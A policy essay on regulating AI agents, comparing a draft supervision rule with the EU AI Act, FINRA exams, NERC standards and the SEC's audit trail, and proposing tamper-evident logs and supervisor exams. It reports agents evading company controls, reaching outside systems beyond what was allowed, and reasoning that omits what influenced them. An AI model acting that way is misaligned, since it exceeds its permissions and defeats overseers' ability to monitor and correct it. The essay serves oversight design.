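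OpenAI now expects staff to respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The draft should include a similar rule. It would help an employee who hesitates to pause an agent, and an examiner could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. The draft should also require monitoring software on every agent, including those under test. OpenAI had such software but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

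Approval and workload limits would have done little. Anthropic's models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without any human input. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, which would take over 580 hours to read at 30 seconds each. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A person could have approved or refused each connection to an outside system, since there should have been very few. But OpenAI's agents were already getting around the company's controls, so they might have connected without requesting approval.

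The draft's rule on incident reports also has a gap, because the three-day deadline for reporting starts only when a company discovers an incident. A company that never looked would never have to report anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and still missed a case from January, which the company found in August. The draft should also require companies to search their records for actions outside the list, perhaps every week.

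An earlier report might also have helped other developers. One outside company, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and Nolan reports that a similar configuration error by Irregular let a Meta model onto the internet. Someone who knew about the January case might have looked for the error elsewhere.

METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could release the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The draft therefore has two deadlines.

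### How the draft compares with Article 14

Rule 3110 already binds American brokers but has no requirements specific to agents. The EU AI Act's requirements are more specific about human supervision but don't apply yet. In July the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

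The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text, as amended) requires developers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system in use to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article sets no deadline for the system to halt and no limit on a reviewer's workload. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles the first part of the draft, but it doesn't explicitly require a named person on duty for each agent.

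Article 14 also requires developers to enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an AI system produces. An examiner can't test awareness directly, as he could a stop button. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard this duty is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer that gives a reviewer two hundred requests a day may cause more of it than the software does. Planted errors would directly measure how much reviewers over-rely on the system, regardless of who caused it.

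The article's easiest requirement to check covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person caught 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the two would together catch about 25% if their checks were independent, and fewer if the second person tended to trust the first.

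Neither article would cover most of the agents discussed here. Paying a wholesaler's invoices is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, and a duty that applies while a system is "in use" would probably not cover a laboratory's test of an unreleased model.

The EU's reasons for the delay are also a warning for anyone who wants a checkable rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, cites the late preparation of both the technical standards that were to supply much of the detail and the national arrangements for checking compliance.

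## What records would an enforcer need?

An examiner checking the draft rule would mostly read records of who was on duty, what the agent did, who approved it and how quickly it stopped. The company under examination produces nearly all of these records. Bernard Madoff's fraud shows the risk of trusting them. His staff invented trades and printed documents to match, and the SEC's inspector general found that the agency never checked the trades with an independent source. The clearing house that held shares for brokers could have told the SEC that Madoff didn't have the shares he claimed.

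An enforcer needs records that a company can't change undetected, or a second set from another source. American securities regulators have been working on this problem for thirty years.

### Share trading before and after the flash crash

For decades, regulators asked brokers about particular trades on paper forms called "blue sheets". Brokers now answer electronically. Their replies identify the customer but cover only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, published in April 2026. The replies therefore can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept them.

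In 1996 the SEC settled a case against FINRA's predecessor over its failure to police its own dealers. The settlement required it to build the Order Audit Trail System, a time-ordered record of orders as well as trades. The system at first covered only Nasdaq-listed shares and later covered all listed shares. But the exchanges kept their own audit trails in other formats, and an order that moved between markets often had no common number to track it by.

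On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 600 points in five minutes (Newsday's *New rule demands improved stock tracking*) and soon recovered most of the loss. Dozens of regulators took four months to reconstruct a few hours of trading during this "flash crash" (Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction*). Their records didn't match, and some were inaccurate or hard to obtain. The SEC concluded that its data systems were "outdated and inadequate" (WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*).

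In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which told the exchanges and FINRA to build one database for all American trading in shares and share options. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes a system that follows each order from its beginning to its execution or cancellation. Suppose an investor asks her broker to buy 500 shares:

1. The broker reports the order, the time and its own number for the order.
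2. The broker passes the order to a trading firm and reports sending it. The trading firm reports receiving it.
3. The trading firm sends the order to an exchange, and both report that too.
4. The exchange reports that 300 shares have traded. The investor cancels the rest, which produces further reports.
5. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, links all these reports through their order numbers and gives the whole chain a single identifier.

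When one firm sends an order to another, both firms report it. If the broker left out the order or changed its size, its report wouldn't match the trading firm's. The two firms could still agree to lie, but neither could change the record alone.

The firms' clocks also have to agree. A new SEC proposal would require most of these clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Knight Capital's router made about 75 trades every 50 milliseconds, so regulators also need the linked order numbers.

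The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) still doesn't cover futures, which have a different regulator. According to the official report on the flash crash, the crash began with a huge automated sale of stock-index futures, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with spoofing in the same futures on the day of the crash. The SEC created the CAT in response to the crash, yet it would not record the orders that regulators blamed for starting it.

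### Who pays for the CAT, and who controls it?

The exchanges and FINRA finished the consolidated audit trail (CAT) in July 2024, twelve years after the rule requiring it. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, and the SEC approved further savings in March, partly by keeping data for less time (XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026)).

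The industry pays these costs. Under a two-year interim arrangement, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and either the exchange or FINRA each pay a third of the charge for a trade, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. An appeals court struck down the previous arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC hadn't adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group that won that case, has also joined a challenge to the new arrangement. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the database.

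Brokers also complain about who controls the CAT. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs it, so a company that owns several exchanges can have several votes, while brokers have none. SIFMA, the brokers' main trade group, blames this structure for "insular decision making" and cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

The other main objection concerns privacy. The original plan would have collected investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The head of the American Securities Association called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", open to hackers and warrantless government surveillance, according to Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The SEC dropped the most sensitive details in 2020 and the rest by January 2026. Regulators can still follow one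 customer's trades through a code, but must ask the broker separately for the customer's name. This protects investors, with little drawback for regulators beyond some delay.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data as now. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Legis1 reports that FINRA, SIFMA, the trading firm Citadel and several exchange companies, including Nasdaq, had already supported public funding. A supervising agency that holds the records can check whether a self-regulator has overlooked something in them, but the database would depend on Congress continuing to pay for it.

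### What an agent's log should contain

An enforcer would need a log that lets an outsider reconstruct what an AI agent did and on whose authority. FINRA already suggests that brokers log their AI agents' activity in detail, but a binding rule would have to specify what the logs must contain.

| Entry | What an examiner could check |
|---|---|
| Agent, individual run and deployer | Which company is responsible, and which of several copies acted |
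| Model version | Whether the model changed before a problem began |
| Instructions, with every change | Whether somebody told the agent to do it |
| Each use of a tool and its result, including blocked attempts | Whether the agent stayed within its permitted actions |
| Each approval or refusal, with the reviewer's name, the times and what she saw | Who decided, with what information and how quickly |
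| Overrides and stops | Who intervened, and how long the agent took to halt |

An enforcer would need records of an agent's blocked attempts for the same reason that market regulators need records of cancelled share orders. An agent that tried forty times to reach a forbidden system and was blocked each time has done no damage, but its owner should know about the attempts.

The log needs the model version because a supplier can change the model without the deployer noticing. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on signals from another company's model. The supplier upgrades the model and the fund's returns shift, but no alarm sounds because no single part has broken. Aldridge and Krawciw also found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclose using AI report a formal policy for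 governing it. A firm without such a policy probably doesn't keep very good logs either.

The log for the wholesaler's suspicious invoice might look like this:

| Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Run 318 of the payments agent opens invoice 4471, using model version 7.2 and instructions dated 3 November | Agent software |
| 09:14:05 | The agent looks up the supplier; the account number on the invoice doesn't match | Accounting system |
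| 09:14:06 | The agent requests a payment of $18,400; the software holds it because the account is new | Permission software |
| 09:31:40 | The accounts manager opens the request and sees both account numbers | Approval software |
| 09:38:15 | She refuses it, noting that the supplier says it hasn't changed banks | Approval software |
| 09:40:02 | She stops the agent while she looks for similar invoices | Stop control |
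| 09:40:09 | The agent halts with no payments in progress | Permission software |

An examiner can see that the manager spent six and a half minutes on the request and that the agent stopped within seven seconds. The log doesn't prove that she called the supplier, but the company's phone bill might. The bank statement should show no payment of $18,400 to the new account.

Several programs contribute to this log because an agent's own account shouldn't be the only record of what it did. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. OpenAI's agents got around several of the company's controls in July, and a log on a computer they could reach would have been poor evidence.

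### How a company can prove it hasn't changed its log

The manager's employer could still alter the log. Suppose she approved the payment without reviewing it, and the company later changed the entry to show a ten-minute review. A technique called hash chaining would expose the change.

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find a second text that produces the same code. The log uses it as follows:

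1. The software computes the code for the first entry.
2. It attaches that code to the second entry and computes a code for the two together. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ), where H is the hash function and hₙ is the code for entry n. Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry.
3. Every hour, the company sends the latest code to the self-regulator, which records when it arrived.
4. If the self-regulator later examines the company, it recomputes the codes from the full log. If the result differs from the code it received at the time, somebody has changed, removed or inserted an entry.

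The third step is essential because a company that kept all the codes itself could alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain in seconds. Once it has sent a code to an outsider, it can't rewrite the entries before it. It could still rewrite the past hour's entries, which is a reason to send codes often.

The codes reveal practically nothing about the wholesaler's suppliers or prices and take up little space. A common hash function produces 32-byte codes, so a year of hourly codes from 10,000 companies would fit on a cheap memory stick.

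Hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. An examiner looking for omissions needs somebody else's records, as in share trading. The bank has a list of payments, and the developer usually bills for use of its model. If the bill shows 20,000 requests and the log only 19,000, the company needs to explain the difference.

### Identifiers and standards

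An examiner can match records from different companies only if the companies use the same name for an agent. Visa already requires a registered identity and a digital signature for agents that shop with its cards. A signature is better than a name alone because anyone can copy a name. Each run of an agent also needs its own number, since one company may operate hundreds of copies at once.

Existing standards cover part of what an enforcer would need. OAuth, which lets people give one app limited access to another, has an extension that can record the person who gave permission and the software acting for that person. This shows an agent's permissions but not its actions. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for logging an agent's name, its model and the tools it uses. Including the text of instructions is optional because it may contain private information, so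 a company could follow the format and still leave out the text an examiner most wants to read.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the logs must also record who checked each result, which comes close to requiring a named reviewer. The Act doesn't require hash chaining or any similar protection against changes to the logs.

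Keeping records for only six months may be too short. Anthropic found in August that a model had reached an outside system in January. Under a six-month rule, the company could have deleted the evidence by then.

Most of the technology exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor AI systems in use, verify what they are or enforce rules on them, and found that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology for fifteen. These are largely one person's judgments, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven he checked. Ansari also warns that this readiness assumes the deployer cooperates. A deployer might instead lie about which model it runs, for example.

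An enforcer can't assume that companies will cooperate, since those it most needs to catch are the most likely to lie. Cloud providers could help by keeping their own records of which customer ran which model, though these would miss models that companies download and run themselves.

### What a complete log still leaves out

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but this record may leave out things that influenced what they did. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models at the time, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influences them, but an examiner can't tell from the log whether they do. The reasoning is still worth keeping because a company has good reason to investigate an agent that writes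 about avoiding a control, though innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that an agent did nothing wrong.

A company's log also covers only its own part of a transaction. Suppose the wholesaler's agent arranges a delivery with a supplier's agent, which passes the job to a haulier's agent. If the goods go to the wrong town, each company's log may show that its own agent followed instructions correctly. To link their logs, the three companies would need to attach a shared number to the job and pass it on, as brokers do with an order. Brokers do this because a regulator requires it, but no single self-regulator covers both wholesalers and hauliers.

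### Should companies keep the logs, or send them to a central database?

Logs that stay with the company until an examiner asks for them, as with the blue sheets, cost the regulator less and keep confidential information safer. But the examiner has to know what to ask for, and some problems are visible only across many companies. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how, in August 2007, forced selling by one or more large investment funds caused losses at other funds connected to them only by similar strategies. Each fund's records could have looked normal until prices moved. Similarly, if a fault in one model caused thousands of agents to overpay suppliers by 1%, each company might dismiss its loss as a clerical error.

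A central database could reveal such a pattern, and storage costs might not be the main obstacle. Dividing the CAT's 2026 budget by its 2024 volume gives a cost of about a dollar per million events. A company whose agents take 20,000 actions a day, with seven log entries for each, would produce about 35 million entries in a working year, which would cost about $35 at that rate. The true cost would be higher because agents' logs contain long passages of text and companies would have to pay for their own reporting systems.

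Confidentiality is a bigger problem. Although the CAT stores orders in a fixed format, the SEC still had to remove the personal details. An agent's log may contain customers' letters, employees' medical notes and the prices a company pays its suppliers. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring its training. An industry-run body could also expose a company's records to its competitors, whose employees would sit on the body's committees.

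*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that banks and other financial firms each monitor their own models and keep the detailed data. Regulators would receive anonymized data from all of the firms and use their own AI agents to look for dangerous patterns, while independent auditors would check the rest. The system is only a design, and it raises the question of who would supervise the regulators' AI agents.

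A self-regulator could start with a simpler system. Companies would keep their full logs for at least two years and send the self-regulator only the hourly codes and reports of a few kinds of event, such as blocked actions, emergency stops and changes of model version. Each report would carry a pseudonym that the self-regulator could trace to a company if it saw a pattern. The self-regulator would see far less than the SEC sees of share trading, but it could work out which logs to request and check whether anyone had altered them.

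## Should people who supervise AI agents have to pass an exam?

A log can show that the accounts manager spent six and a half minutes on a payment request, but not whether she knew what to look for. Her employer could train her, but might do it badly. In the securities and power industries, people in certain jobs must also pass an exam set by an outside body. Since 2017, FINRA has required this of some of the people responsible for trading algorithms.

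### Exams for traders and their supervisors

A securities trader must pass the Securities Industry Essentials exam, which covers the basics of the business, and FINRA's *Series 57*, a specialist exam with 41 questions on trading and nine on records, reporting and settlement. A principal who supervises traders must also pass FINRA's *Series 24*, which has 150 questions grouped by what principals do, including 32 on supervising trading. The pass mark is FINRA's usual 70%. A member firm must sponsor anyone who takes the Series 57 or the Series 24.

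These exams don't keep many people out. More than 70% of candidates who first took one of FINRA's three most popular exams in 2024 passed on that attempt, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). Those who fail can retake the exam after 30 days for each of the first two failures, and after 180 days for later ones. On 19 January 2027, FINRA will shorten these waits to 15 and 60 days.

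FINRA's predecessor introduced the current waits between exam attempts in 1989, partly to make candidates study instead of memorizing the questions they had just seen. FINRA thinks shorter waits are now safe because each candidate sees only a few of the thousands of questions in its banks. A new exam for agent supervisors would have no such bank at first.

Registered people must also complete their FINRA-assigned courses by 31 December each year (FINRA, 2026). Anyone who misses the deadline becomes inactive and can't do work that requires registration. Each firm must assess its training needs every year and write a plan to meet them.

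### The people behind trading algorithms

In 2015 FINRA reasoned that an algorithm that sends orders to the market does much the same work as a human trader, so the people who create it should have to qualify as traders. The resulting rule, explained in FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons* (2016), requires the Series 57 exam for anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares and certain other securities, and for anyone who supervises that work from day to day.

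FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who understood both the trading strategy and the code. In its example, a head trader designs the strategy and a lead developer runs the team that programs it. Both must register, but the junior developers don't have to. If the lead developer's usual boss isn't registered, the firm can assign a supervisor from the trading side.

A firm that buys a finished algorithm has no designers to register, but whoever monitors the algorithm's performance must still be a registered trader. This requirement is close to a licence for supervising an agent. The rule covers automated systems that generate orders, so it would presumably include an AI agent that trades shares. It would not cover an agent that only recommends trades.

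Knight Capital's accident shows two gaps in this rule. Knight's router split large orders into smaller ones, so its lead developer would have to register today. But FINRA doesn't require registration for staff who only connect an algorithm to the firm's systems, which probably describes the technician whose mistake set off the accident. The exam's two subject headings also don't mention writing, testing or shutting down software, and a candidate could know the trading rules well without knowing how to stop a faulty router.

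### Certified operators on the grid

Under NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, only certified operators may hold control-room jobs running the high-voltage grid in real time. The broadest certificate, for regional coordinators, covers eight subjects, including emergencies, voltage, and balancing supply with demand. Certificates last three years, and renewing one has traditionally required 140 to 200 hours of approved training, including 30 hours of simulations.

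An auditor can check compliance with this rule from a list of posts, the operators' certificates, and the work schedules. If a company puts even one uncertified person in charge of a post, NERC classes that as a severe violation.

The certificate shows general knowledge, so the company must separately verify that each operator can do the particular job. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires a company to list its real-time tasks, review the list every year, and verify that its operators can perform each task. When a task changes, the company must verify its operators again within six months. Companies that manage the grid's most critical limits must also train operators for emergencies on a simulator or something similar, though the standard doesn't set a number of hours. FERC approved an earlier version of the standard but ordered NERC to add training for staff at local control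 centres (FERC, 2020).

Nuclear operators face a harder test, given by the government. The NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* describes a written exam of 75 questions with a pass mark of 80%, plus an operating test. Operators must pass both kinds of test again to keep their licences. The operating test is the best model for supervising agents, because a person may know what a stop button is for and still press it too late.

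### What a licence adds to a company's own training

A national exam sets the same minimum for a company and its rivals. A company's own training may suit its agents better, but a company that wants to save money can cut that training short, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

A licence can also come with a public record. Investors and prospective employers can look up a broker's past in BrokerCheck. The regulator can remove a broker from the whole industry, whereas an employer can only remove him from one firm. The National Law Review pointed out that FINRA's 2016 rule gave the regulator power to discipline people who create or modify an algorithm that breaks the rules.

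The power to bar people matters most when the person is at fault. FINRA's data showed that many advisers found new jobs in the industry after misconduct, which a bar would have prevented. But if the wholesaler gives its manager two hundred requests a day and a self-regulator bars her for approving them unread, the wholesaler can give her replacement the same workload.

### Does licensing improve quality?

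The drawbacks of licensing are easier to find than the benefits. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers with a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung later compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27% on average.

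The evidence is mixed on whether higher pay reflects better work. In a study of an online marketplace for home repairs, Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. Customers can't always judge whether wiring is safe, so their satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that requiring midwives to have a licence in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives at that time had little formal training, so meeting even a modest requirement could teach them something that saved lives.

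The best evidence on financial exams comes from a change to the Series 66, an exam for investment advisers. In 2010 the state regulators who own it reduced the share of questions on rules and ethics and added more technical material. Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter found that advisers who passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later. This suggests that the content of an exam can affect how people behave years afterwards. But everyone in the study had passed an exam, so the study doesn't show what would happen without one.

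Exams don't prevent all misconduct, because the 7% of advisers with a misconduct record worked in an industry with many compulsory exams. Knowing that it is wrong to mislead a customer is also different from noticing the one bad payment in a long queue, and none of these studies tested whether an exam improves that kind of attention.

Licensing could even make supervision worse. If licensed supervisors cost 18% more, a company has a reason to hire fewer of them and give each one more agents to watch. An exam would therefore need to come with a workload limit, such as the draft rule's 50 decisions a day.

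### An exam for agent supervisors

A useful exam would take place mostly on a simulator. The examiner could begin by describing a job for an agent, such as paying a wholesaler's invoices, and asking the candidate to list the actions the agent is permitted to take. The examiner would then instruct the agent to do things it shouldn't and count how many the list fails to block.

Next, the candidate reads the logs of several finished runs and explains what happened in each and who authorized it. In one run, a payment might match its approval even though the reviewer saw only the old account number. In another, the agent might report a success that the bank's record contradicts. These questions have definite answers, so two examiners should give the same mark.

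The candidate also works through a queue of requests that contains planted errors, and loses marks both for approving bad requests and for refusing good ones. Scores on this part would probably overstate how well people do at work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. To match the error rate in the earlier example of a large company, where one request in a thousand was faulty, an exam with 20 errors would need 20,000 requests, far too many for one sitting. An exam can therefore show that a person can recognize an error, but the self-regulator would still need to plant errors in her daily work to find out whether she catches them there.

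Finally, the candidate watches a running agent and has to stop it when something goes wrong. The examiner measures the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the halt. Some runs should contain unusual but harmless behaviour, to catch candidates who stop everything. At least one should copy what happened to FirstEnergy in 2003, with a display that freezes without warning. A candidate who assumes the frozen display means all is well should fail that part.

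Industries could share much of this exam and add their own specialist parts, as FINRA does with its basic exam and the Series 57. Anyone who supervises an agent needs to know how to read a log and stop a run. The wholesaler's manager also needs to know that fraudsters send invoices with changed bank details, and a broker's supervisor needs to recognize a misleading promise about returns. The employer would then check that each person could supervise the employer's own agents, as power companies do with their operators.

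Exam material about particular products would go out of date fastest. FINRA's *Help Shape the Future of the Series 7 Exam* (2026) announced a survey of brokers about their current work, which FINRA would use to update one of its main exams. Updating an exam this way may be quick enough for a job that changes slowly, but an exam built around answering a coding agent's approval requests would have been out of date as soon as Anthropic made auto mode the default. NERC allows six months to check people on a changed task, which would also be too long when a supplier updates an agent overnight. The common exam should therefore cover skills that last, such as checking an agent's account against an independent record. Employers should test people on each product's controls before they supervise a new version.

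Even so, an exam for everyone who supervises an agent would be hard to justify on this evidence. Under the draft rule, a company that ran an agent around the clock would need a responsible person on duty 168 hours a week, which would take at least five people working 40-hour weeks. A utility can afford five licences more easily than a wholesaler can. A self-regulator could require the exam where an agent's mistakes can kill people or spread through a market, and give other companies the simulator to use in their own training. It could then compare the planted-error scores of people who had and hadn't passed the exam before deciding whether to extend the requirement.

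### Thomas's safety officers and the certificates now on sale

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggested that an AI self-regulator could require a licence for a different group, the safety officers who sign off on the required evaluations of leading developers' models. Each leading developer would name its safety officers, who would also form a committee across companies, modelled on one at NERC, that could warn the self-regulator's board directly about new risks. Thomas compares this to the professional bodies for actuaries and lawyers, but doesn't say what an officer would have to know or do to earn the licence.

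His main reasons are personal accountability and a credential that officers can take to another employer. An officer under pressure to approve a dangerous model would know that a false signature could end her career, and that she could refuse, resign and still be qualified to work for a rival. The credential may protect her less than it seems to, because there are only about a dozen employers and they might all avoid hiring someone known for refusing. The licence also wouldn't apply to the wholesaler's manager.

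Commercial certificates already exist. The privacy association IAPP has offered one in AI governance since 2024, and ISACA, an association for technology auditors, offers others in AI auditing and AI security. They may teach useful things, and an employer could show one to an examiner as evidence of training. But they are not licences, so a person can supervise an agent without one. FINRA's Series 57 exam, by contrast, is a legal requirement for people who monitor trading algorithms, although it was designed for traders.

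### Who takes the blame?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, was looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticized Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

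The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The Uber driver deserved some of the blame because she could have watched the road, but she didn't decide that one person should do the job alone.

A licence could make this problem worse, because a company could cite its licensed supervisor as proof that it had done its duty. NERC's certification standard gives a certified operator "ultimate responsibility" for the work of uncertified staff at her post. That is reasonable when she sits beside a trainee and can see what he does, but not for someone supervising an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. FINRA's 2016 notice has a better rule, under which a firm remains responsible for its algorithm's activities even when it registers the right people or buys the algorithm from someone else.

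Planted errors could help a self-regulator decide when to punish an individual. If licensed supervisors miss a certain kind of planted error as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, a supervisor who misses a real one at work has done no worse than most of her colleagues, and the self-regulator should look at the system she was using. It would have a much stronger case against a supervisor who approved requests without opening them, ignored an alarm, or signed off on a test that never took place.

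The company should answer for what it controls, including the workload, the display and the stop button. A licence could help if it gave supervisors a right to refuse. The manager could then decline to supervise an agent she had no reliable way to stop, report the problem to the self-regulator without losing her job, and leave the agent switched off until her employer fixed it.

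## Can a self-regulator's rules keep pace with AI agents?

FINRA proposed a rule on the people behind trading algorithms, and firms had to follow it 22 months later. Grid standards have taken more than three years on average. AI models change much faster. In 2026 they went from failing a hard reasoning test almost completely to scoring perfectly on it in eight months. A supervision rule could be out of date before it takes effect, but only in the parts that depend on what agents can do.

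### How long a rule takes

FINRA describes the route for an ordinary rule:

1. Staff draft the rule, estimate its economic effects and present it to committees of member firms.
2. The board lets staff either ask the public for comments or go straight to the SEC. FINRA has lengthened its usual comment period from 45 to 60 days.
3. Staff revise the rule and file it with the SEC, which publishes it and usually takes comments for another 21 days.
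4. The SEC has up to 240 days from publication to approve or reject the rule. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.
5. FINRA announces when firms must start to comply, for example 30 days later.

The 240-day limit covers only one of these steps. In March 2025 FINRA asked for comments on a simpler rule about brokers' outside jobs. The SEC approved it in September 2026, but FINRA's agenda the next month still gave no start date. FINRA's plan to loosen advance approval of advertisements is moving no faster. Comments closed in September 2026, FINRA expects to file with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, and the SEC's decision could come as late as early 2028. These are too few examples to establish an average, but a year and a half to two years seems normal for an important rule.

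NERC's timelines vary more. NERC (2022) reported that some projects took less than a year, while one on how operators communicate ran from 2007 to 2014. Agreeing on a project's scope alone took about nine months on average for projects begun in 2019, up from four months in 2016. Approval can be slow even when most voters agree. A cybersecurity standard won about 94% of the vote in autumn 2024, but FERC (2026) didn't approve it until March 2026.

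NERC tried to speed up its rulemaking in 2023 by allowing shorter comment periods and letting popular drafts skip the final vote. In May 2025 it told FERC that it had found no significant reduction in total time. The shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all projects. Meanwhile, the committee that oversees drafting had become more cautious. It chose slower consultation for five of the six new projects for which staff had recommended the quicker kind, compared with three of 16 before the reform.

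NERC's board accepted a more radical plan in February 2026. According to *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*, by the consultant Shockley, NERC's staff will write the first draft of each standard with AI tools, the industry will normally vote once, and the target for the whole process is 12 to 18 months. Shockley worries that whoever configures the AI tool will shape every standard before anyone who runs a power grid has read it. An AI self-regulator that did the same would have a further problem, because it would probably use a model built by one of its own members.

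### Ten years of warnings about the cold

In February 2011 a cold spell froze equipment at power plants in Texas and nearby states, and about 4.4 million customers lost power at some point. That August, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners protect their equipment against the cold and inspect it before each winter. NERC also received a proposal for a mandatory standard but published voluntary guidance instead.

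Cold weather disabled plants again in 2014 and 2018. In 2019 FERC and NERC staff recommended a mandatory standard, and NERC started work on one. According to NERC, the project met "significant resistance" and spent about a year on its scope. NERC had not finished the standard when a much worse storm reached Texas in February 2021.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to the cold, though not every victim had lost electricity. FERC and NERC found that frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures at power plants and fuel shortages another 31%. About four fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum that the owner said the plant could withstand, and nobody had made the owners prove those figures.

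| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | FERC and NERC staff recommend winter protection |
| July 2019 | Staff recommend a mandatory standard |
| February 2021 | Texas outages |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first mandatory rules, on winter plans, inspections and training |
| February 2023 | FERC approves a stricter standard for power plants but orders improvements |
| April 2023 | The rules of August 2021 take effect |
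| February 2024 | FERC approves rules for grid operators' planning and emergencies |
| October 2024 | A revised standard for power plants takes effect |
| September 2025 | FERC approves a further revision |

According to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, the February 2024 rules followed a joint report from November 2021, so even after a disaster on this scale, the rules took more than two years.

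Nearly twelve years passed between the first recommendation and the first enforceable rule. Drafting took about eight months of that, so faster drafting would have made little difference. The main obstacle seems to have been that companies that would have to pay for winter protection could prevent a rule from being written. If companies that use AI agents voted on workload limits, they could block them too.

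### How fast agents change

METR measures AI models by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the models can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person about 12 hours. For an 80% chance, the task length fell to 1 hour 10 minutes, and this figure matters more to a company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised.

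METR found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Its revised estimate, from January 2026, was a little over four months for models released since 2023. If the length doubles every d months and a rule takes t months to make, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in that time.

| Time to make the rule | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
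|---|---|---|
| 8 months (the SEC's maximum review) | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 18 months (upper end of NERC's new target) | 6 times | 23 times |
| 22 months (FINRA's rule on algorithm developers) | 9 times | 45 times |
| 3 years (roughly NERC's past average) | 35 times | 512 times |

At the faster rate, tasks would grow from 12 hours to more than three months of full-time work in the 22 months that FINRA needed. The bottom row deserves little trust because few trends continue unchanged for three years.

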